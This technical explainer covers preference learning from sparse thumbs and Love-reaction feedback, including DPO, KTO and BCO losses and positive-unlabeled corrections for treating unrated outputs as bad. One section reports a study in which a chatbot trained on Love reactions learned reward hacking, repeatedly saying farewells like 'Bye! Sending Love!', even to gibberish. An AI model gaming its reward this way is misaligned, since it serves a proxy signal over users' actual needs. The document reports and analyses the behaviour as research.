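# Treating unrated model outputs as unlabeled data in preference learning

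## What are unrated outputs, and where do they enter training?

Preference learning trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Paid annotators compare responses, users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and the developer adjusts the model to write more of what people approved. These judgments cover only a small fraction of what a deployed model writes. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of the messages from Meta's AI chatbot receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to a response.

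An unrated response is a model output that no person has judged, whether or not anyone saw it. Most responses in a log of model outputs are unrated, and many of them are good. Developers who train on such a log often store the missing reaction as a zero, the same value that a bad response would get. The effect of that zero depends on the loss function, the formula that training minimizes.

### How feedback becomes a loss

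Let x stand for a response together with the prompt it answers. A reward model is a model trained on human feedback to score how good a response is, and r(x) is its score. Developers usually train it on comparisons, in which an annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability:

P(x₁ preferred to x₂) = σ(r(x₁) − r(x₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

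Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. If x_w is the response that the annotator preferred and x_l the one that lost, the training loss is an average over all such pairs:

L_RM = −E[log σ(r(x_w) − r(x_l))].

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, so each ranking supplied 6 to 36 pairs. The loss falls as the reward model scores the preferred response in a pair further above the rejected one. It depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a comparison does not establish that either response is good. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the responses in a comparison may all be correct or all be incorrect, and the model can still learn from their ordering.

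Yes/no feedback concerns one response at a time. Write y = 1 for a good response and y = 0 for a bad one. The standard loss is binary cross-entropy:

L_BCE = −E[y log σ(r(x)) + (1 − y) log(1 − σ(r(x)))].

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats as ideal a loss that raises the scores of good responses and lowers the scores of bad ones. A developer could compute this loss only by knowing what users really thought of every response.

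The developer can then use the reward model to train the language model, called the policy and written p_θ. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty of strength β keeps the policy close to p_ref, a frozen copy of the starting model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. Under the penalized objective, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to p_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/β). Solving for the reward gives β log[p_θ(x)/p_ref(x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two responses to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is an implicit reward, r_θ(x) = β log[p_θ(x)/p_ref(x)], and the DPO loss:

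L_DPO = −E[log σ(r_θ(x_w) − r_θ(x_l))].

Each step makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and the steps are largest on pairs the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. Training a language model directly on feedback in this way is called preference optimization.

DPO needs pairs, and a chatbot user normally sees one answer. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based on the psychological theory that people judge gains and losses against a reference point, works on unpaired ratings. Its loss averages these terms:

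- for a thumbs-up response, λ_D · [1 − σ(r_θ(x) − βz₀)]
- for a thumbs-down response, λ_U · [1 − σ(βz₀ − r_θ(x))]

The loss falls when approved responses rise above the reference point and disapproved ones fall below it. The reference point, z₀, measures how far the policy as a whole has drifted from p_ref, so indiscriminate drift does not lower the loss. The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate for unequal numbers of approved and disapproved responses. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving the approved responses between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the disapproved ones.

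Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, reached a similar loss (BCO) by another route. Because log σ(a + b) is always greater than log σ(a) + log σ(b), the binary cross-entropy of the implicit reward is an upper bound on the DPO loss, and pushing down the bound constrains the DPO loss too. Their version is:

L_BCO = −E_up[log σ(r_θ(x) − δ)] − E_down[w(x) log σ(δ − r_θ(x))].

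The training objective favors giving thumbs-up responses an implicit reward above δ and thumbs-down responses one below it, where δ is a moving midpoint halfway between the two groups' average implicit rewards. The weight w(x) makes the prompts in the thumbs-down data resemble those in the thumbs-up data. If a model writes well and codes badly, most of its approvals will come from writing prompts and most of its complaints from coding prompts. Without the weight, training on this data would confuse the topic of a prompt with the quality of the response.

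All of these losses take approved and disapproved responses as inputs, but have no input for responses that nobody judged.

### Where unrated outputs come from

In deployed products, the largest source of unrated outputs is users who leave no feedback. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, gave a thumbs up or down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%). In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), users of a public tool that reviews research papers voted on 690 of the 27,587 comments shown (2.5%), with 407 votes up and 283 down. Feedback was more frequent in *Ai2 Scholar QA* (2025), where users of a service that summarizes scientific literature left 2,433 thumbs ratings for about 30,200 questions, and 85% of the ratings were positive.

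The 85% figure may not hold for all of Scholar QA's answers, because the mix of good and bad among rated responses is a poor guide to the mix among unrated ones. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study that uses thumbs data from Anthropic's assistant Claude, cautions that raters are self-selected and may respond mainly to notably helpful or notably problematic answers. The mix of ratings also depends on how feedback is collected. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 exchanges from WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations, and used a language model to classify each user's next message. About 82% of these messages carried no explicit feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive, whereas most of Scholar QA's thumbs were positive.

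Limited annotation budgets also leave outputs unrated, since a developer can sample many more responses than it can pay people to rate. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected 800,000 labels on individual steps of solutions to mathematics problems. They generated multiple solutions per problem and sent annotators only the most convincing ones that ended in a wrong answer, because those were the most informative about the reward model's mistakes. This rule left solutions with right answers unlabeled, so treating the unlabeled solutions as bad would have been nearly backwards.

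The remaining source of unrated outputs is training itself. OpenAI fitted InstructGPT's reward model on 33,000 prompts with human rankings, then trained InstructGPT on 31,000 further prompts that had no human labels. The policy generated responses to these prompts, and the reward model scored them. These outputs are unrated too, because a reward model's score is not a person's judgment. Jung and colleagues mention that some training methods go further and use the model's own completions as the rejected half of a pair.

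### Unrated, bad, neutral and never shown

A response is rated bad when a person has looked at it and disapproved. A response that loses a comparison is not necessarily rated bad, because it may be a good answer that was compared with a better one.

A neutral rating is also a judgment. Lightman and colleagues let annotators mark a step neutral if it was subtly misleading, or valid but a poor idea, so that the researchers could decide later how to count it. Peng and colleagues instead use "neutral" to classify users' follow-up messages. In a sample they inspected by hand, about 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. Those users had moved on without judging the answer, so it is unrated.

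Unrated responses include some that a user saw and some that nobody was shown. If a user saw a response and left it unrated, the missing like is weak evidence against it, because a good response would have had some chance of being liked. The missing like is not evidence about quality when nobody saw the response.

### Notation and a worked example

Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, supply the notation for this situation. The true quality y is 1 or 0, and usually nobody observes it. The mark s is 1 if someone marked the response as good and 0 otherwise. A mark implies quality, so s = 1 guarantees y = 1, but s = 0 is compatible with either. The class prior π is the true share of good responses in a stated pool. The rating propensity is the probability that a good response gets its mark:

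e(x) = P(s = 1 | y = 1, x).

If e(x) is the same for every good response, the labeling is random. This assumption is called SCAR ("selected completely at random"). Under the weaker assumption of uneven labeling, called SAR ("selected at random"), e(x) may vary with observed features of the response or its context. In an example from Wang and colleagues, users often copy a satisfying answer to a factual question but rarely copy a line of open-ended chat, even when they like it.

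Now take a log of 10,000 responses, all shown to users, of which 6,000 are good and 4,000 bad. Users like each good response with probability 0.1 and never like a bad one. The expected counts are these:

| | Liked (s = 1) | Unrated (s = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (y = 1) | 600 | 5,400 | 6,000 |
| Bad (y = 0) | 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

The class prior in the whole log is 0.6. Among the unrated responses the good share is

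π(1 − e)/(1 − πe) = 0.54/0.94 ≈ 57.4%.

When a user leaves a response unrated, the chance that it is good falls only from 60% to 57.4%. Because the two figures differ, a prior must state which pool of responses it covers. In this log, the liked and unrated responses come from one sample, which Bekker and Davis call the single-training-set scenario. In their case-control scenario, the unlabeled responses are a separate random draw from everything the chatbot writes, so 60% of them would be good.

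Even when the propensity is low, few good cases may be hidden among the unlabeled ones if good cases are rare. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) compared hospital reports with radiologists' readings of the same images. The reports omitted 14 of 32 enlarged hearts (43.8%) but only 16 of 142 cases of fluid around the lungs (11.3%). Yet fluid was present in 19.8% of the cases whose reports did not mention it, while an enlarged heart was present in 7.2% of the cases whose reports did not mention one, because fluid was much more common overall.

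### Four options

The developer with the log of 10,000 responses can leave out the 9,400 unrated ones. Peng and colleagues did this with most of their neutral group and kept about 186,000 examples with clearer feedback. But they had complaints to train on, which this log lacks. A yes/no reward model trained only on the 600 likes can push its loss toward zero by giving every response a very high score.

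Naive negative labeling restores the contrast by training as if every unrated response were bad. Han and colleagues trained a reward model on one million examples, labeled 1 for a Love reaction and 0 for none, after raising the share with reactions to 10%. The zeros are accurate labels for the narrower question of whether a user will leave a Love reaction, and across ten model versions the average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in live reaction rates. The zeros are less reliable as labels of quality, and the reward model sometimes marked down valid refusals, which rarely get Love reactions. In the log of 10,000 responses, naive negative labeling mislabels 5,400. KTO's weights could offset the imbalance between positive and negative labels, with λ_D between roughly 15.7 and 23.5 when λ_U is 1, but they would not correct the wrong labels.

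A developer can also have a model assign labels, called pseudo-labels, to unrated responses. Peng and colleagues relabeled a neutral case as positive when the same user had praised a nearby answer and an embedding model found the two messages similar enough. This added about 12,310 positive examples, a 29% increase. Their evidence for the rule was a check of only 20 cases, 90% of which fit it.

The remaining option is to treat unrated responses as unlabeled and correct the loss, as in positive-unlabeled (PU) learning, which learns to tell good examples from bad when only some of the good ones are marked. In its best-known form, the developer first computes the loss as if every unlabeled response were bad, then subtracts the good responses' contribution, estimated from the marked ones. Kobayashi and colleagues put such a correction into DPO, and Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing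 LLMs with Binary Feedback*, put one into a BCO-style loss, with other users' writing as the unlabeled data. Wang and colleagues instead estimate, for each unrated response, the probability that the user was satisfied but did not act. All three methods need information about π or e(x) that the likes alone do not provide, since 1,000 good responses with a propensity of 0.6 would also have produced 600 likes.

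## When does counting unrated outputs as bad do harm?

Naive negative labeling mislabels 5,400 of the 10,000 responses in the log, yet a reward model trained on that log can still rank them correctly. The harm depends on whether every good response is equally likely to get a like, and on how the developer uses the scores.

### Why wrong labels can leave the order intact

With enough data, the output of a flexible enough model trained on likes approaches P(s = 1 | x), the probability that a response with features x gets a like. Let g be the share of responses with features x that carry a like. If the model gives each of them probability q of having a like, its expected binary cross-entropy is −[g log q + (1 − g) log(1 − q)], which is lowest at q = g.

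Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, worked out how this probability relates to quality. Only good responses get likes, so every liked response is both good and liked:

P(s = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 and s = 1 | x)
= P(s = 1 | y = 1, x) · P(y = 1 | x)
= e(x) · P(y = 1 | x).

The chance of a like is the rating propensity times the chance that the response is good. Elkan and Noto then assumed random labeling, under which e(x) is the same constant c for every good response:

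P(s = 1 | x) = c · P(y = 1 | x).

In the log of 10,000 responses, c is 0.1. A response that is 90% likely to be good gets a score of 0.09, and one that is 50% likely to be good gets 0.05. Both scores are far too low as estimates of quality, but they rank the two responses correctly.

Many uses of a reward model depend only on how it ranks responses. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Dividing all the scores by ten does not change which response is kept. Bekker and Davis note that cut-offs based on recall, the share of good responses that pass, also still work. Under random labeling, the liked responses are a random sample of the good ones, so a cut-off that passes 90% of the liked responses will pass about 90% of all good responses. A score cut-off fixed in advance is riskier. With c = 0.1, no score should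 exceed 0.1, so a filter set at 0.5 rejects everything and would need to be set at 0.05 to have the intended effect.

Elkan and Noto tested the result on a database of proteins. Their positive examples were 2,453 records from a specialized collection, and their unlabeled examples were 4,906 records from a general one. An earlier manual check had found that 348 of the unlabeled records belonged in the specialized collection. They measured ranking by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. A classifier that counted every unlabeled record as negative had an AUC of 0.9895, compared with 0.9912 for one trained on the true labels. But this was an easy case, because only 7% of the unlabeled records were hidden positives, whereas 57% of the unrated responses in the log of 10,000 are good.

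Han and colleagues tested whether a language-model reward model trained on yes/no labels for single responses can rank two answers to the same prompt. From each pair in a public dataset of comparisons, they kept one response at random and labeled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. This model was about 3% less accurate at picking winners than one trained on the full pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Because people had judged every response labeled 0, the test supports the yes/no format but does not measure the effect of counting unrated responses as bad.

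### Wrong levels and wrong gaps

In the yes/no loss, σ(r(x)) is the predicted probability, so the reward r(x) is the log-odds, log[P/(1 − P)]. Multiplying the probability by c does not multiply the log-odds by c. It lowers all of them, and it squeezes the high ones together. With c = 0.1:

| Chance that the response is good | Correct log-odds | Chance of a like | Log-odds under naive negative labeling |
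|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.595 | 0.1% | −6.907 |
| 10% | −2.197 | 1% | −4.595 |
| 50% | 0 | 5% | −2.944 |
| 90% | 2.197 | 9% | −2.314 |
| 99% | 4.595 | 9.9% | −2.208 |

The gap between a response that is 90% likely to be good and one that is 99% likely to be good shrinks from 2.40 to 0.11. The gap between 1% and 10% starts at the same size but shrinks only to 2.31. In general, a small gap around a response with probability p of being good shrinks by the factor (1 − p)/(1 − cp), which is close to 1 for poor responses and close to 0 for excellent ones. Naive negative labeling thus preserves the difference between terrible and mediocre responses but nearly erases the difference between good and excellent ones, which make up most of the output of a policy that already writes well.

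These gaps determine how strongly training favors one response over another, because the best policy weights each response by exp(r(x)/β). With β = 1, training would multiply the probability of the 99% response relative to the 90% response by 11 if the log-odds were correct, but by only 1.11 with the naive log-odds.

If the developer knows c, dividing the predicted probability by c before taking the log-odds corrects the gaps. But when the corrected probability is close to 1, a small error in c can change the log-odds a lot. For example, dividing a predicted probability of 0.099 by the true c of 0.1 gives 0.99, but dividing it by an estimate of 0.11 gives 0.9, which lowers the log-odds from 4.6 to 2.2.

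Wang and colleagues took datasets with known quality labels and hid some of the positive labels at random, which keeps the propensity constant among good responses. Naive negative labeling then explained only 12% of the variance in true quality on HelpSteer and 15% on UltraFeedback. Variance explained is low whenever predictions are far below the truth, even if their order is perfect, so these figures are evidence that the predicted levels were wrong, but they don't measure how good the ranking was.

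### A smaller reward loses to fixed weights

Some developers use the predicted probability as the reward instead of the log-odds. Under random labeling, every score shrinks by the same factor c, so the gaps between scores keep their relative sizes. But the training objective usually includes terms besides the reward.

The penalty on drift from p_ref is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If the reward shrinks by c and β stays as it was, the objective becomes

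c · E[P(y = 1 | x)] − β · KL.

Dividing by c, which does not move the optimum, gives

E[P(y = 1 | x)] − (β/c) · KL.

With c = 0.1, the policy trains as if the penalty were ten times as strong, so it stays closer to the starting model than the developer intended. A developer who tunes β by looking at the results will correct for this even without knowing c. The problem remains if the developer reuses a β that worked with fully rated data.

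A small reward can also slow training. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. Reward variance is how much the reward differs among responses the policy is likely to write. Even a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly can therefore train a policy extremely slowly, and do worse than a less accurate model with more variance. Multiplying the reward by c multiplies the variance by c², so with c = 0.1 the variance falls by a factor of 100 and the minimum time in their bound rises by a factor of about 4.6.

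Razin and colleagues note that developers commonly normalize rewards to remove such differences in scale. Normalization cancels c when the reward is a probability, but it does not restore the squeezed log-odds. Suppose three responses are 10%, 90% and 99% likely to be good. The gap between the top two should be 35% of the whole range of log-odds. Under naive negative labeling with c = 0.1 it is 4%, and it stays at 4% after normalization, which stretches the whole range evenly.

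The scale also matters when a developer adds several rewards together. Suppose that response A is 90% likely to be good and has a safety score of 0.5, while response B is 50% likely to be good and has a safety score of 0.6. With equal weights and correct quality scores, A totals 1.4 and B totals 1.1. Naive negative labeling with c = 0.1 shrinks the quality scores to 0.09 and 0.05, so A totals 0.59 and B totals 0.65. The naive scores still rank A above B on quality, but quality now has less influence on the total than the developer intended.

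*Quark Medical Alignment* (2026) describes this problem in the training of a medical language model. It reports that when developers add rewards directly, those with larger numerical ranges dominate smaller but critical ones. The setting is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method that samples several responses to each prompt and rescales each response's reward by the average and spread of its group. With a single reward, this rescaling cancels c. With several rewards, GRPO rescales only their sum, so c remains in it.

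Normalizing each reward before adding them together solves this. *GDPO* (2026) normalizes within each group of responses, while *Quark Medical Alignment* uses averages and spreads measured once on the starting policy. Other changes to the normalization may not help. *CorrGRPO* (2026) prevents a large reward from dominating the denominator used for rescaling but doesn't change the sum in the numerator, so a reward shrunk by naive negative labeling would still make up only a small share of that sum.

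### Few likes make noisy scores

The guarantee about order assumes enough data, and low propensity makes the useful data scarce. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) proves that when events are rare, the variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of events, not the total number of examples. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2021) extends the result to a broader class of models that includes neural networks. For a reward model trained on likes, the events are the likes, so a million messages with a like rate of 0.1% provide only about 1,000 events. The precision of the scores depends on that count, and halving the standard error takes four times as many likes.

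The same theory justifies discarding most of the negative examples. Wang, Zhang and Wang showed that this loses no precision in large samples, provided that the remaining negatives still far outnumber the positives. Copying the positives to balance the data is worse because it can reduce precision, as Wang found.

Discarding zeros at random also leaves the squeezed gaps between scores unchanged. Likes become less rare in the data, but the model still predicts likes rather than quality. If the developer keeps every like and a fraction ρ of the zeros, the odds of a like in the remaining data rise by a factor of 1/ρ, so every log-odds score rises by the same constant, −log ρ. Keeping one zero in a hundred adds 4.6 to every score, and the gap between the 90% and the 99% response is still 0.11.

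A model that is too simple adds another error. Teisseyre, Mielniczuk and Łazęcka analyzed logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of features through the S-shaped curve σ, in *Different strategies of fitting logistic regression for positive and unlabelled data*. If this curve describes quality exactly, the chance of a like is c times the curve, so it levels off at c instead of rising to 1. No logistic regression on the same features has that shape, so the naive model fits badly even though a logistic model of quality would be correct.

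Whether this misfit changes the ranking depends on the data. When the features follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution centered at zero, Teisseyre and colleagues proved that the naive model shrinks all the weights by the same factor, which is at most c. This does not change the ranking. They proved that the weights also share a common factor for a wider class of distributions, but not for all. For other data, the naive weights may point in a different direction from the true ones and the ranking can change, even though every good response had the same chance of a like.

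A large language model is flexible enough to learn a curve that levels off at c, given enough examples. A developer with few likes may have to train a small model on frozen features instead, as Wang and colleagues did in their experiment on hidden labels.

### Uneven propensity can reverse the order

All of this assumed that c is the same for every good response. If the propensity varies, the order itself can be wrong, with any amount of data. Take two responses:

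| | Chance of being good | Propensity | Chance of a like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 50% | 0.40 | 0.200 |
| Response B | 90% | 0.05 | 0.045 |

B is much more likely to be good, but A is more than four times as likely to get a like. A perfect predictor of likes ranks A first, so best-of-n sampling picks A. More data reinforces this ranking, and normalizing the scores does not change it.

The order reverses when the factor by which the weaker response's propensity is higher exceeds the factor by which its chance of being good is lower. In this example, the propensities differ by a factor of 8 and the chances of being good by a factor of only 1.8. Reversals become easier as a policy improves, because its responses become more similar in quality. If one response is 95% likely to be good and another 85%, the weaker one ranks first if its propensity is just 12% higher.

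Some unevenness in how often users give likes is harmless. If users give more likes when they discuss recipes than when they discuss tax law, but treat all answers to the same prompt alike, then e(x) depends only on the prompt. It multiplies the score of every candidate answer to that prompt by the same number, so best-of-n still picks the right one. Comparisons across prompts go wrong, for example when a developer trains on the highest-scoring conversations from the whole log. Comparisons within a prompt can go wrong when features of the response, such as warmth or length, affect likes more than they affect quality.

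Counting unrated outputs as bad also preserves the order of responses if better responses always have higher propensities. Bekker and Davis describe an assumption of this kind, in which an example's propensity rises with its chance of being positive. Both factors in e(x) · P(y = 1 | x) then rise together, so their product ranks responses correctly. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020) discusses a more general condition called invariance of order, under which one example is at least as likely to be positive as another exactly when it is at least as likely to carry a label. This condition is plausible for a user who saves likes for the best answers, but it fails for users who copy factual answers far more readily than equally good chat, as in Wang and colleagues' example.

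Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, say that propensity is seldom constant in practice. They give examples from outside language modeling. Blocklists of malicious software contain mainly the well-known kinds, and doctors mostly diagnose well-understood diseases. Propensity weighting, which gives a like more weight where likes are rarer, can correct for this, but it requires an estimate of e(x).

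### Love reactions at Meta

Han and colleagues applied naive negative labeling to a chatbot in daily use. They trained their reward model, P[Love], on 1 million examples, after raising the share of Love reactions from about 0.1% to 10%. The model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and each example contained a prompt, the response and up to ten turns of earlier conversation.

P[Love] predicted reactions well, with an AUC of 0.85 on 5,000 conversations from after the training period. When it scored ten chatbot versions' answers to the same 10,000 prompts, the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the versions' live Love rates. None of these versions had been trained for Love reactions.

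The zeros are correct labels for predicting reactions, and become false negatives only when someone treats the score as a measure of quality. The 0.95 compares averages over thousands of prompts, so it doesn't show that P[Love] can rank two answers to the same prompt. The AUC compares responses from different conversations, so it may partly reflect topic, since Love reactions were more concentrated in certain topics, such as emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing.

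Han and colleagues then used P[Love] to train a chatbot based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, together with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The weights on helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 throughout, and the weight on Love varied. At each step the policy wrote four responses, training favored the one with the highest score, and a KL penalty limited the drift. They tested three variants on live users, with at least 1 million prompts for each:

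| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Love reactions are rare, so a 28% rise means that about 0.128% of messages received one instead of 0.1%. The 95% confidence interval for the rise is about 19% to 37% for the aggressive variant and about 1% to 19% for the moderate one.

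The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and Love rates rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The aggressive variant also showed reward hacking, raising its score by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of giving better answers. It overused farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and when a user repeatedly typed gibberish, it said goodbye every time. Both Love-trained variants asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Users often leave a Love reaction at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one.

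Under Elkan and Noto's equation, that factor of two means either that farewells are more likely to be good than other messages, or that users are more inclined to react to a good farewell than to another good message. If more than half of the chatbot's messages are good, farewells cannot be twice as likely as average to be good, because the probability would exceed 100%. Part of the difference must then come from users being more inclined to react to good farewells, or from users reacting to farewells that are not good responses.

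Valid refusals show the opposite pattern. They are good responses with a low propensity, like response B in the table of reversals, and P[Love] sometimes marked them down. Han and colleagues tried to remove the misleading examples from the training data with a safety classifier, but this helped only marginally, and they relied on the safety reward to offset the bias.

Part of the damage may come from what a Love reaction means, not just from the zeros. Han and colleagues chose the signal as a sign of satisfaction because, among several kinds of feedback, it had the strongest positive correlation with whether new users were still active in their second week. But P[Love] was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. If users send hearts to warm answers that are wrong, some of the positive labels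 are wrong too. Correcting the zeros would not fix those errors, because positive-unlabeled learning assumes that every marked output is good. The weight on the reward also played a part, since the moderate variant used the same reward model but did not repeat farewells as the aggressive one did.

Han and colleagues did not train a comparison model that treated the zeros as unlabeled, so their study cannot separate these causes. Under the equation, a correction that assumes a constant propensity rescales the scores but keeps their order, so with enough data it would probably pick mostly the same response out of four, including farewells. To change the picks, a correction would have to account for users reacting to some good responses, such as farewells, far more readily than to others, such as refusals.

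## How can a loss be corrected when no response is known to be bad?

Positive-unlabeled learning corrects the loss by subtraction. A developer who knows the average loss over all responses and the average loss over the good ones can work out the average loss over the bad ones, without knowing which responses are bad.

### Subtracting the good responses

Let ℓ(r, 1) be the loss on a response with score r if the response counts as good, and ℓ(r, 0) the loss if it counts as bad. The derivation uses four averages:

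- G⁺, the average of ℓ(r, 1) over the good responses
- G⁻, the average of ℓ(r, 0) over the good responses, which is what they would cost if they all counted as bad
- B⁻, the average of ℓ(r, 0) over the bad responses
- U⁻, the average of ℓ(r, 0) over the whole pool, good and bad together

The true loss, or risk, weights the good and the bad responses by their shares of the pool:

R = πG⁺ + (1 − π)B⁻.

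The developer cannot measure B⁻, because no response carries a bad rating. But the pool is a mixture of the same two groups, so

U⁻ = πG⁻ + (1 − π)B⁻.

Rearranging gives (1 − π)B⁻ = U⁻ − πG⁻, and putting this into the first equation gives the PU risk:

R = πG⁺ + U⁻ − πG⁻.

The developer can estimate every average on the right-hand side. U⁻ needs no labels. Under random labeling, the liked responses are a random sample of the good ones, so averages over the likes estimate G⁺ and G⁻. The class prior π has to come from another source, such as a small audit.

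For example, a classifier might accept 80% of the good responses in the log of 10,000 and 20% of the bad ones, with each mistake counting as a loss of 1. The good responses it rejects contribute 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. It accepts 4,800 good and 800 bad responses, so U⁻ is 0.56. Subtracting 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 then removes the loss that U⁻ includes for correctly accepted good responses. Naive negative labeling would instead count as mistakes the 120 liked responses that the classifier rejects and the 5,120 unrated ones that it accepts.

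| | Accepts 80% of good, 20% of bad | Rejects everything |
|---|---|---|
| True error | 20% | 60% |
| Error under naive negative labeling | 52.4% | 6% |
| PU estimate | 0.12 + 0.56 − 0.48 = 20% | 0.60 + 0 − 0 = 60% |

A developer who compared the two by their naive error would choose the rule that rejects everything.

The PU estimate matches the true error only on average. With 600 likes, a separate pool of 10,000 responses and a known π, its standard error for the first classifier is about 2 percentage points. A random sample of about 400 fully rated responses would give the same precision.

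The correction also restores the gaps between scores. With the yes/no loss and enough data, the score that minimizes the PU risk is the true log-odds that a response is good, so the scores again separate excellent responses from merely good ones.

### Which loss functions work

Du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2014), in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, derived the first unbiased version of this risk. Their version requires a loss whose two values, ℓ(r, 1) and ℓ(r, 0), always add up to 1. Counting mistakes is such a loss. In that case G⁻ = 1 − G⁺, and the PU risk simplifies to

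R = 2πG⁺ + U⁻ − π.

The constant −π does not affect training. The rest is naive negative labeling with different weights, a total of 2π on the liked responses and 1 on the pool. In the log of 10,000 responses, each liked response gets a weight of 0.002 for being liked, minus 0.0001 because it is also in the pool as a supposed bad response, which leaves 0.0019. Each unrated response gets 0.0001, so a like should weigh 19 times as much as a missing like.

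KTO's two terms also add up to 1 when their weights are equal and the reference point is fixed, so setting λ_D to 19 and λ_U to 1 would apply the PU correction. The extra weight on the likes would offset the effect of the wrong labels on average. The value 19 happens to lie within the range of 15.7 to 23.5 that follows from KTO's general advice on weights, but the right weight depends on π and can lie outside that range for a log with more good responses.

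Du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama also showed that the hinge loss, a common choice for classifiers, is unsuitable here. It falls in a straight line until a response is on the correct side by a set margin, and is zero from there on. Its two values do not add up to a constant, so the simplified formula contains an extra penalty on good responses, and this penalty grows with π. In their tests on nine pairs of handwritten digits with π = 0.9, the hinge loss gave an error of about 9.9% on every pair, which is what a classifier gets by accepting practically everything. The ramp loss, whose values add up to 1, gave errors between 1.4% and 8.9%.

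No loss of this kind is convex, however. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so if the scores are linear in the model's parameters, training cannot get stuck short of the best solution. The same three researchers found a convex alternative in *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015). It uses different loss functions for the positive and the unlabeled examples. The PU risk stays convex if the original loss is convex and

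ℓ(r, 1) − ℓ(r, 0) = −r.

The liked responses then contribute −π times their average score. This term is linear in the scores, so adding it to a convex loss leaves the loss convex.

Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017) sorted common losses by these conditions in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*. In the formulas, z is r for a response that counts as good and −r for one that counts as bad.

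| Loss | Formula | Values add up to 1 | Convex PU risk | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | max{0, min{1, (1 − z)/2}} | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sigmoid | 1/(1 + e^z) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−z)) | No | Yes | No |
| Squared | (z − 1)²/4 | No | Yes | No |
| Double hinge | max{0, (1 − z)/2, −z} | No | Yes | No |
| Hinge | max{0, 1 − z} | No | No | No |

The yes/no loss for reward models is the logistic loss, so a developer can keep it and add the subtraction. Convexity helps little with a neural network, because the network's scores are not linear in its parameters. Kiryo and colleagues therefore chose the sigmoid loss for their networks, because its gradient is never zero.

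### Why the estimate can fall below zero

The difference U⁻ − πG⁻ equals (1 − π)B⁻, so its true value cannot be negative. An estimate from samples can be negative, although this is unlikely for a classifier chosen in advance. For the classifier that accepts 80% of good responses and 20% of bad ones, the difference is 0.08 and its standard error is about 0.011.

Training chooses the classifier by minimizing the estimate, and a flexible network can do this by memorizing the likes. Suppose a network accepts only the 600 liked responses and rejects everything in a separate pool of 10,000. Then G⁺ = 0, U⁻ = 0 and G⁻ = 1, so the estimated error is −60%. The network rejects every new response, so its true error is 60%. Including the likes in the pool raises the estimate only to −54%.

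With the logistic loss, the estimate has no lower limit if the network can raise the scores of the 600 liked responses without changing the others. Each point added to one of those scores lowers the estimate by π/600 = 0.001 through the likes and raises it by at most 0.0001 through the pool.

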